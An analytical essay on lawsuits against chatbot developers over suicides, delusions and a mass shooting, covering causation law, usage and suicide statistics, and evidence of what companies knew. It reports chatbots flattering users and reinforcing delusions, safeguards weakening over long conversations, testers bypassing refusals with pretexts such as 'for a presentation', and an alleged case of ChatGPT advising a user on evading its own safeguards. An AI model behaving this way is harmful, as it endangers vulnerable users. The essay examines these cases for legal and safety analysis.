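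California softened this rule in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a widow blamed her husband's suicide on the defendants' threats and humiliation. The appeals court said a careless defendant is liable if the injury produced a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse to die. If the person understood the act and could have refrained, the law does not treat the careless defendant as having caused the death. A defendant who meant to cause serious distress is liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the person could have refrained.

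Families suing under the rule for careless defendants can use months of messages about a plan as strong evidence that the company could have foreseen the death. But those messages also suggest deliberation, which is hard to reconcile with the irresistible impulse the rule requires. Plaintiffs whose relatives became delusional, as in *Gavalas*, may fit the rule better. The rule for deliberate defendants doesn't require such an impulse, but a chatbot's message does not show that anyone at the company intended distress. It is less clear how far *Tate* applies to strict product liability, where carelessness is not the issue.

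Another exception covers people whose job includes preventing suicide. In *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), the California Supreme Court let the family of a psychiatric patient sue the hospital that had admitted him after an earlier attempt. It makes little sense to let a suicide excuse a defendant who had a duty to guard against it. But in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the same court refused to extend that duty to church counsellors, although they knew that the young man they counselled had been suicidal. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is more like the church counsellors than the hospital. The families suing OpenAI can answer that the Nallys complained mainly of a failure to refer their son to psychiatrists, while their own complaint is that ChatGPT made things worse.

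When a user kills somebody else, that crime can also break the chain of causation, though it usually doesn't if it was the very danger the defendant should have guarded against.

### The chat history in *Raine*

The Raines' evidence is largely their son Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide from Adam, and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

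OpenAI replied in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats shows Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Neither the parents' counts nor OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals to help proves much. A message that recommends a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so the counts may overlap. It matters more when the referrals came, how Adam responded, and what ChatGPT wrote next.

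OpenAI has a stronger argument in Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, which it says he described to ChatGPT. If that is true, his parents will find it harder to show that ChatGPT gave him the idea, and they will have to argue that it made an existing danger worse. But OpenAI can't easily argue that the danger was unforeseeable if he had told ChatGPT about those thoughts and its own system had flagged him repeatedly.

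OpenAI also places part of the blame on Adam Raine and the people around him. In its filing, quoted by MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company says Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* quotes its claim that the harm was partly due to his "failure to heed warnings" and to others' failure to respond to his distress. OpenAI's lawyers also say he disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

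These arguments are more likely to reduce the damages than to end the case. California divides responsibility according to fault, so jurors could accept that Adam ignored warnings and that adults missed signs, and still decide that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death. The claim that Adam disguised his requests depends on how convincing his explanations were. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the Crisis Text Line charity, describes tests in which a chatbot refused a question from a fictional 13-year-old but often answered once the tester said it was "for a presentation" or "for a friend". If Adam's explanations were that flimsy, jurors may blame ChatGPT's safeguards more than they blame him.

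### What a full transcript can prove

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that Adam's parents had quoted "selective portions" of the chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family has since chosen to keep only part of them sealed. A complete transcript would show who raised suicide first, whether ChatGPT discouraged Adam from talking to his family, and whether its safeguards weakened as the conversations went on. It could also show whether his plans became more definite before or after particular replies.

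The order of events deserves more attention than the last few messages. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a commentary on chatbot safety, users who get into trouble tend to drift into it over days or weeks, and risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. An expert who reads only the final night's messages could miss the period when a different reply might have helped.

Even a complete transcript does not show what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had replied differently. It does not record conversations at home, lack of sleep, or how he understood what he read. People also lie to chatbots or try out ideas they don't mean. Experts will have to combine the transcript with school and medical records and the memories of people who knew him.

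Proving that a chatbot caused harm is difficult even when the patient is alive. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who reached an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. They had excerpts from his chats, in which the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, but they still classified the episode as substance-induced. A jury could find that the chatbot contributed to such an episode, but a defendant would argue that the drugs caused it.

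### Evidence from users and patients

OpenAI has the most evidence on how often these conversations happen. In October 2025, its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

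These are people in distress, whom ChatGPT may have harmed, helped or not affected. OpenAI also cautions that its system flags some conversations wrongly and that its estimates could change materially. The figures are hard to compare with national estimates. *Suicide Data and Statistics*, from the US public health agency CDC, estimates that 4.6 million American adults planned a suicide attempt in 2024, but OpenAI's figures are weekly, and the company did not report how many of the same users reappear from week to week.

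In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2025) searched Danish psychiatric records for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The records covered nearly 54,000 patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients, and the researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients, PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports. Worsening delusions were the most common problem, in 11 cases. Some other patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms. The university says the study does not document a causal link.

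The largest American study of this kind comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026 and found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI. Chatbot use had apparently made the psychosis worse in 28 of them. For 17 of those 28, it was their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among the other patients.

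The researchers classified 18 of those 28 cases as ones in which the chatbot amplified existing symptoms, and only three as ones in which it set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person. If that pattern is typical, most plaintiffs with delusions will have to argue that a chatbot aggravated an existing illness. The law allows such claims, but it is harder to put a value on the harm the chatbot added.

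Bergson and colleagues think their 28 patients, 0.013% of the total, fit OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The match is probably a coincidence, since one figure counts patients over more than three years and the other counts messages. Their figure is probably too low, because doctors rarely asked about chatbots in 2023. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weak evidence that the model was to blame, because ChatGPT had many more users by then and doctors had heard more about the problem. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation. They did not follow comparable patients who never used a chatbot.

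Surveys have a related weakness. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These figures rest on the teenagers' own accounts, not on records of the conversations. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, finds that people who depend on chatbots tend to have more mental health symptoms. The chatbots may cause the symptoms, or people may turn to chatbots because they are already unwell.

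Experiments would normally settle a question of cause, but most existing ones test chatbots instead of people. Researchers send scripted messages and grade the replies. In a similar OpenAI test, clinicians reviewed 630 replies from difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and found 52% fewer undesirable answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. A family could use that result to argue that a safer design was feasible, but it does not show that fewer users died. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were acceptable.

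In an August 2026 review, Zuromski and colleagues found no prospective research on how chatbots affect young people's suicide risk over time. They also cite a survey in which 3% of student users said an AI companion had stopped them from attempting suicide. Chatbots could prevent some deaths and cause others, and the total number of deaths might not reveal either effect. A family's claim depends on the chatbot's effect on one person, although its benefit to others could count in its favour under the risk-benefit test.

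### Why the number of lawsuits proves little

In their petition to the San Francisco Superior Court, the plaintiffs' lawyers cited an estimate of 67.7 million weekly ChatGPT users in the United States. The age-adjusted national suicide rate was 13.7 per 100,000 people in 2024, according to KFF's *Suicide Deaths*. At a rate of about 14 per 100,000, some 9,500 of those users would die by suicide each year, or about 180 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

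If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, it would cause about 95 more deaths a year. That would be a very serious harm, but it would be too small to detect in the national total. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives a provisional count of 48,789 suicides in 2025, and chance alone would typically move a total of that size by about 220 in either direction. Ordinary changes can be larger still. Suicides fell by 492 between 2023 and 2024, according to figures in *US suicide rate declines 2%* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

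The same arithmetic shows what national statistics can rule out:

| Assumed rise in users' suicide risk | Extra deaths a year | Share of all US suicides | Share of users' suicides due to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 95 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 10% | About 950 | 2% | 9% |
| 100% | About 9,500 | 19% | 50% |

The national number of suicides fell by 35 in 2025, while use of ChatGPT was growing fast. If ChatGPT doubled the risk for its average user, the number would have jumped. Unless something else prevented thousands of deaths at the same time, the average effect must be far smaller than a doubling. Plaintiffs therefore can't rely on population statistics alone, as the Bendectin families tried to do. They need evidence about the individual, or about a smaller group at higher risk, such as people who tell a chatbot that they are suicidal.

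Figures for suicide attempts are no easier to interpret. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, by Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, covers 3,184 American facilities. Among patients aged 12 to 17, the share of emergency visits that involved a suspected suicide attempt fell by 20.8% between 2021 and 2025. A developer could present this as evidence of safety, since chatbots spread during those years. A plaintiff could reply that the share rose by nearly 8% between 2024 and 2025. But it rose mostly because other emergency visits fell, while the number of suspected attempts grew by only about 2%. These figures are weak evidence for either side, because the pandemic and many other factors affected them.

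The roughly 90 lawsuits are an even worse measure. Thousands of ChatGPT users die by suicide each year. Some will have discussed suicide with it, and their families may reasonably suspect that the conversations contributed, even if they made no difference. A harmless chatbot could therefore attract many suits, and one that caused hundreds of deaths could attract few if most of the families never sued.

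### A study that could tell

The logs in the lawsuits come almost entirely from people who were harmed. To learn whether a chatbot's replies affect the risk of harm, researchers also need logs from similar users who were not harmed. They could identify users whose messages showed suicidal intent, record which version of the chatbot each one had, link the accounts to death certificates and hospital records, and compare outcomes between versions.

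The comparison would be most convincing if users had been assigned to versions at random. Nobody could ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot believed to be dangerous. But companies often release updates gradually, and if a company chose the first users at random, the rest would form a fair comparison group for a few days or weeks. This comparison would also address nearly the same question that a jury has to answer in a design case, whether a safer version would have changed the outcome.

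Such a study would have to be very large. Even if researchers could link every American user to the death records, a 1% effect on users' deaths would be about the size of one year's chance variation. A real effect would be easier to see among the users who show signs of suicidal intent, roughly 100,000 Americans a week based on OpenAI's percentage. Researchers could also count suicide attempts, since the CDC estimates that 2.2 million adults attempted suicide in 2024, about 45 for every death.

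Zuromski and colleagues propose a smaller study that outsiders could run now. Researchers would follow adolescents at high risk, for example after a hospital stay, and survey them several times a day about their mood and suicidal thoughts. Volunteers would share their chat transcripts so researchers could see whether particular conversations came before a change in mood. The study could identify harmful patterns, but it would have too few participants to measure an effect on deaths.

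For the larger study, developers such as OpenAI have the conversations, the flags and the record of which model each user had, while health agencies and hospitals have the records of deaths and attempts. The study could start with OpenAI's October 2025 update. The company estimated that the update had cut unsatisfactory replies about self-harm and suicide by 65%, but it did not report whether fewer of the users in those conversations later attempted suicide.

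## What do the suits show about what developers knew?

A family that can prove causation usually still has to show what the developer knew, or should have known, and when. Knowledge matters for negligence and failure-to-warn claims, and a jury can hardly award punitive damages without it. Since 2024, plaintiffs have made many claims about what developers knew, but very little of the public evidence comes from documents that a court forced a developer to hand over. Most of it was in the news, in a company's statements or on the user's computer before anyone sued.

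The main claims, and where the evidence for each came from, are these:

| Claim | Source of the public evidence | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety testing to a week | Press reports quoting staff; former employees | OpenAI said it did not cut corners |
| OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's rules on self-harm | OpenAI's published rules | It denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death |
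| OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages | His own chat history, probably scored by his parents' lawyers | ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times |
| ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations | OpenAI's statement, August 2025 | Admitted, but OpenAI did not say when it found out |
| An update made GPT-4o too agreeable | OpenAI's statements, spring 2025 | Admitted |
| Google considered the Character.AI founders' earlier chatbot unsafe to release | Press reports; published research | Google says it had no role in Character.AI's models |
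| OpenAI restored a stalker's account after a "Mass Casualty Weapons" flag | Emails that he copied to his victim | OpenAI says it learned of the situation in April 2026 |
| OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account and did not tell the police | Press report, then OpenAI's confirmation | Admitted |
| OpenAI's leaders overruled staff who wanted to call the police | Press report citing people at the company; allegation | OpenAI denies that public relations played a part |
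| A co-founder told OpenAI's board that Sam Altman lied | Sworn testimony in *Musk v. Altman* | The board backed Altman after an outside review |

Only the claim about Altman's honesty comes from compelled evidence, and that case was a dispute between founders.

### GPT-4o's safety testing

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Adam Raine's parents allege that Altman brought the launch forward to beat a Google event by one day, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* attributes the one-week figure to "reports" and gives no source for the claim about Altman.

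The best-known report is a *Washington Post* article from July 2024. One employee told the paper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, said the process had been "squeezed". OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

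The article deserves some weight, because people who worked at OpenAI had little to gain by criticising the company. But the preparedness team was looking for dangers such as help with biological weapons, so the allegation would fit a lawsuit over a catastrophe better than it fits *Raine*. A rushed week of those tests does not show that OpenAI neglected to test how GPT-4o would talk to a suicidal teenager, and a longer round might have revealed nothing about that.

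The complaint also quotes former employees. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work. Both were speaking generally. Leike's most specific criticism was that his team had too little computing power for its research.

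OpenAI voluntarily published better evidence about testing in its system card for GPT-5, an August 2025 report on the model's safety tests. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when testers sent a single message and graded the reply, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single messages, although it had designed the model for long conversations.

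That inference is reasonable, although the newer test also used harder conversations, which may explain part of the gap. The card does not show that anyone at OpenAI had seen the lower score before Adam died in April 2025. This may not matter much for negligence, since a company can be at fault for failing to run an obvious test.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a post that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions. It said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that went against those safeguards. This is probably the most useful admission in the case, but OpenAI did not say when it learned this. If staff knew before April 2025, the family can argue that the company kept supplying a product with a known fault, but if they found out later, the post shows only that the fault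 existed. A dated test report or internal message would show when they knew.

### The rules on self-harm

OpenAI changed its written rules for ChatGPT twice in the year before Adam's death. Under guidelines from July 2022, the chatbot was supposed to refuse to discuss self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that", according to TIME. On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI told the model to give users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

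OpenAI published these rules, so the two sides can argue about them without discovery. They disagree mainly about motive. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that OpenAI made an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The complaint supports this mainly with the timing of the changes, the rise in OpenAI's valuation and its competition with Google.

OpenAI could have had a better reason, since a person who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may take a flat refusal as a rejection. Under the May 2024 rules, as Futurism points out, ChatGPT was also supposed to encourage users to seek support and provide crisis resources when applicable. The complaint leaves this out of its opening summary, though it mentions the crisis resources later. OpenAI's main reply to the suit, that ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times, is consistent with those instructions. But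 a chatbot could follow them by repeatedly recommending a hotline while keeping a suicidal teenager talking for hours. OpenAI could have tested for that, and only internal records would show whether it did.

The Raines allege that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and that his messages about self-harm rose tenfold after OpenAI changed its rules in February. The timing suggests the change may have contributed, but Adam's condition was also getting worse, which could have produced the same increase under the old rules. OpenAI's written rules also describe how it wants a model to behave, so a change in them does not establish that the model Adam used changed at the same time.

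Another change may matter more in the delusion cases. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) for Jane Doe, the woman suing over her former partner's harassment, alleges that the 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to reject a user's false premises and that OpenAI had dropped this instruction by the time it released GPT-4o. The same lawyers represent the Raines, so the two complaints' similar accounts of OpenAI's rules do not corroborate each other.

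### The flags on Adam Raine's messages

The Raines claim that OpenAI's software tracked their son's decline as it happened. According to their complaint, the system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, scoring 181 above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had also recorded that he was 16.

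Fortune (2025) published the figure of 377 the day after the family sued, before any discovery could have happened. The complaint attributes at least one score to OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that outside developers can use to check text and images for harmful content. The passage about the scores doesn't explain how the lawyers got them. They most likely exported Adam's conversations and ran them through the tool after his death.

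If so, the scores show what OpenAI's technology could have detected in Adam's messages, not what the company recorded at the time. The complaint blurs this distinction by saying that the system "flagged" the messages, but also describing what an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed". Even if OpenAI did record the same flags, they would not prove that any employee saw them.

The figures still help the family argue that OpenAI should have known. A company that offers other businesses a tool for detecting self-harm can't easily argue that detection was impossible. Over half of the flagged messages scored 50% or less, and OpenAI could reasonably ignore a single ambiguous message. It would be harder to defend ignoring 23 messages that scored above 90%, all from one account that its own software had identified as a minor's.

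One score complicates the complaint's claim that OpenAI had "every capability needed" to intervene. On the night Adam died, he uploaded a photograph showing that he was in immediate danger. The lawyers say the tool scored it at 0% for self-harm. A jury could treat the score as evidence of a defect, but it also suggests that automatic detection was less accurate than the "up to 99.8%" that the complaint quotes from OpenAI's documentation.

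In its post of 26 August 2025, OpenAI explained that it sent conversations about harming other people to human reviewers, who could contact the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That may explain why nobody contacted the authorities about Adam, but not why the software let the conversations continue. The plaintiffs point out that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text.

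### The over-agreeable update

OpenAI has written most openly about a different problem with GPT-4o. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model so flattering and agreeable that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explained in two posts that some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version, so it went ahead. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

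OpenAI disclosed in blog posts that testers had raised doubts about an update to GPT-4o and that it had released the update anyway. A plaintiff would normally need discovery to learn this. The Raines, who are suing OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, quote its admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". But Adam died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so it cannot have contributed to his death. The complaint doesn't mention this where it quotes the admission. At most, the posts suggest that OpenAI had no good way of measuring flattery while Adam was using the model.

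The admissions are much stronger evidence for people harmed later. On 4 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It withdrew the model that week but restored it within days. Anyone harmed by GPT-4o after that can argue that OpenAI had publicly identified the danger and still supplied the model. OpenAI replies that it withdrew the faulty update and has improved since. According to Fortune, the company said GPT-5 had made significant progress in reducing flattery and emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. That is a reasonable defence of GPT-5, but it also implies that a safer design was feasible.

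### Google and Character.AI

Much of Megan Garcia's evidence that Google knew of the danger was public before she sued. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that Google executives rebuffed Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, the engineers who later founded Character Technologies, and said at least once that their chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. In a January 2022 paper on LaMDA, the model behind the chatbot, both men, writing with colleagues, warned that people might share personal thoughts with a chatbot that imitates a human.

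The paper is good evidence that the founders knew of a general risk two years before Sewell Setzer died. But knowing that people may confide in a chatbot is very different from knowing that a 14-year-old might die after doing so. Shazeer also gave another reason for leaving Google, telling an interviewer in 2023 that large companies saw too much "brand risk" in launching anything fun. If Google was mainly afraid of embarrassment, its refusal to launch is weaker evidence that it foresaw injuries.

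Google has said that it and Character Technologies were separate companies and that it never had a role in designing or managing the app's models. The August 2024 licensing deal does not by itself contradict this, but it could have led Garcia to useful evidence. A company about to pay $2.7 billion normally investigates what it is paying for, including complaints and safety problems. Any records Google kept of such an investigation might have shown what each company knew by August 2024, which was after Sewell's death. The parties settled before any such records became public.

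### The stalker's account

Jane Doe has no access to her former partner's conversations with ChatGPT, according to a footnote in her complaint. Her evidence about OpenAI comes from the reports he generated about her, what he told her about the chats, and his emails with the company, which he copied to her as part of the harassment.

According to those emails, OpenAI deactivated his account on 28 August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and the company upheld its decision the same day, saying it had reviewed the account carefully. The next day it restored his access and told him it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. He then sent OpenAI's safety team a link to a report that scored Doe's character and gave her full name. The team treated his message as a login problem.

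Doe wrote to OpenAI herself on 13 November. She identified him as her stalker, explained how he was using ChatGPT and asked the company to ban him. OpenAI replied from its support address that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", and she alleges she heard nothing more. In January 2026 police arrested the man, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. The court later found him incompetent to stand trial.

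If the emails are genuine, they are as good as documents from discovery as evidence of what they cover. OpenAI says it first learned of the situation on 8 April 2026, which is hard to reconcile with its reply in November. The company may mean nobody senior knew before then. A jury might not accept that, since Doe wrote to the two addresses where a company would expect such warnings.

The emails do not support everything in the complaint. Doe's lawyers write in their introduction that a human reviewer restored an account containing a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". But Doe learned of that title from a screenshot the man sent on about 25 September, almost four weeks after OpenAI restored the account, so the reviewer may never have seen it. The lawyers themselves later cite the title as a sign that his behaviour had worsened since the restoration. The emails Doe quotes, which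 OpenAI signed as a team, also do not establish that a person decided to restore the account.

It is also unclear from the complaint what triggered the flag. The man wrote obsessively about breathing, suffocation and supposed mass deaths of unborn babies, so an automatic system could have mistaken a medical delusion for interest in weapons. If so, OpenAI may have correctly judged the flag to be a mistake but still missed that the man was disturbed and fixated on a real woman. In April 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to give Doe the chat logs, which should make it clear whether this happened.

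### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

The strongest evidence that a developer knew about a dangerous user before an attack came out before any lawsuit. OpenAI acknowledged that its misuse-detection systems identified Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 and that it banned the account without telling the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story in February 2026, shortly after the attack. OpenAI confirmed it afterwards, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). One victim's family sued in British Columbia in March, and the first suits in a US court followed on 29 April.

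The newspaper reported that about a dozen employees had debated what to do. According to The Standard's summary, some thought the messages indicated real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered referring the account to the police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). The company's policy was to alert the authorities only when a risk was imminent, because wider reporting could itself cause harm.

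In a letter to the Canadian government later in February, OpenAI executive Ann O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account to the police if it came across it now, according to the news report *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. In his April apology to the town, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026).

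These statements show that OpenAI had information in June 2025 that it now considers serious enough to report to the police. They are not an admission that it broke its own rules at the time or should have known an attack was coming. Federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, so plaintiffs' lawyers may struggle to show a jury the new referral policy.

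The plaintiffs need to show more about what staff concluded and who decided against calling the police. The April complaints blame OpenAI's leadership in general, while the September complaints blame the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, and its head, Chris Lehane. The September complaints allege "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it.

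Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. According to Bond, he also said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, not to Lehane. An organisation chart and the messages from June 2025 would quickly show who is right. Kwon's statement leaves open whether some investigators recommended calling the police and somebody else overruled them.

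The government of British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September. It wants compensation for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. It cites whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Dozens of victims had already made the same accusation, but the public evidence for it still comes largely from one newspaper's sources.

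OpenAI has filed dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the victims' suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It also fought to keep the shooter's conversations secret and lost (Owen, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley set 8 December for their release, with limited redactions (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*).

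The conversations should allow readers to check the allegation that she was planning violence with a gun. They could also confirm or refute the claim that ChatGPT advised her on getting around its own safeguards, which Mother Jones published in September and Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* repeats. If the messages are specific about a place or a time, OpenAI's decision will look much worse. The logs will show what the shooter wrote, but to learn what OpenAI's staff made of it, the plaintiffs also need the reviewers' notes and the messages in which employees argued about the police.

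### What *Musk v. Altman* made public

OpenAI's leaders have already had to answer questions under oath about how they ran the company, in a lawsuit that did not involve an injured user. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued in February 2024, alleging that Altman and others had broken the company's founding agreement by putting profit ahead of AI safety. He took the case to federal court that August. The trial began in late April 2026, and on 18 May the jury decided for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late.

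Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave the testimony that bears most directly on safety. Musk's lawyers questioned him in October 2025, and the transcript became public through a court filing. Sutskever confirmed that in 2023 he had written a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. The board then dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid", and reinstated him within days. The Raines cite the dismissal in their complaint as a sign that Altman had misled the board about safety.

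Sutskever's testimony gives the plaintiffs limited help. He was under oath and had worked closely with Altman, but he said most of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. His memo also predates GPT-4o. It could help a jury decide whether to believe Altman on other subjects, but it contains no evidence of what he knew about suicidal users.

Twelve former OpenAI employees voluntarily submitted a brief in April 2025. They wrote that OpenAI had forced departing staff to sign lifetime agreements not to criticise it, and that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew about the agreements. The brief was unsworn, and OpenAI's lawyers did not cross-examine its signatories on it. Still, such agreements would help explain why so much of the evidence about GPT-4o's testing comes from anonymous sources.

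The trial also produced an admission about a different company, which that company would be unlikely to volunteer. OpenAI's side asked Musk whether xAI, his own AI developer, had trained its Grok chatbot on the output of OpenAI's models. He first called this a general practice among AI companies, then answered "Partly" when pressed on whether that meant yes.

This evidence became public for several reasons. Musk's fraud and unjust enrichment claims survived early challenges, so his lawyers could demand documents and question witnesses. The case also went to trial because neither side settled. Musk could afford years of litigation, and he had asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charity, so a payment to him would have given him little reason to stop. A family whose lawyers are paid only if it wins has much stronger reasons to accept a private settlement. At the trial, witnesses had to testify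 in open court, and the court let the public listen live.

The subject of the lawsuit also limited the evidence. Musk's claims concerned promises among the founders, so the relevant records were their old messages about money and control, not how ChatGPT answered people in distress. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, was outside the scope of the trial, which restricted what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could say as an expert witness. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so it made no finding on whether OpenAI had put profit ahead of safety.

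## Why does much of the evidence stay out of public view?

Families suing over a chatbot usually have good reasons to settle, and what their lawyers have learned then tends to stay private. While a case continues, court orders keep most of the company's documents from the public. Other evidence is unavailable because nobody recorded or kept it.

### Settlement

Legal Newsline reports that by 13 January 2026 the Social Media Victims Law Center had settled all its claims against Character Technologies, its founders and Google over harm to children. The firm described a "comprehensive settlement in principle" and praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety. Its client Megan Garcia had called the same app "dangerous and untested" fifteen months earlier, so the two sides probably negotiated the statement's wording. The firm also said the families would keep campaigning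 for safer AI, so the deal seems to let them speak about the subject in general, though perhaps not about the money or the company's files.

Discovery in *Garcia* had begun but was probably far from complete when the case settled. In September 2025, Megan Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had read messages her son Sewell sent in the minutes before he died (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). Her lawyers had cited those messages eight days earlier in a brief against the two founders. The parties announced their settlement four months after her testimony, before a trial could make more of the evidence public.

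Neither side appears to have said what happened to the material. A typical protective order requires lawyers to return or destroy confidential documents soon after a case ends, though they can usually keep copies of what they filed. Legal ethics rules forbid a settlement that stops a lawyer from bringing similar cases, so Garcia's lawyers could sue Google on behalf of another family and request the same records, knowing from the first case what to ask for.

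A grieving family can reasonably prefer a private settlement. A trial would have put Sewell's sexual conversations with the chatbots before a jury and the press, and defence lawyers would have questioned his parents about his mental health and their supervision. The family could still have lost on causation or the First Amendment, after years of appeals. Character Technologies went bankrupt nine months later, which makes the decision look even wiser, because a family that held out for a verdict might have won a judgment the company couldn't pay.

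Confidential settlements mostly hurt people outside the case. Other users don't learn what the company knew, and later plaintiffs have to fight for the same documents again. A company may pay extra for confidentiality, and a family's lawyers can't refuse a good offer for the public's sake, because they owe their loyalty to the client.

### Protective orders and sealed filings

Outsiders have the most trouble getting documents that the parties exchange but never file with the court. A federal judge can restrict their disclosure for "good cause", which includes protecting trade secrets. The lawyers often agree on a blanket order that lets each side mark its own documents confidential without a judge reviewing them first. Plaintiffs' lawyers accept such orders because they get the documents months sooner.

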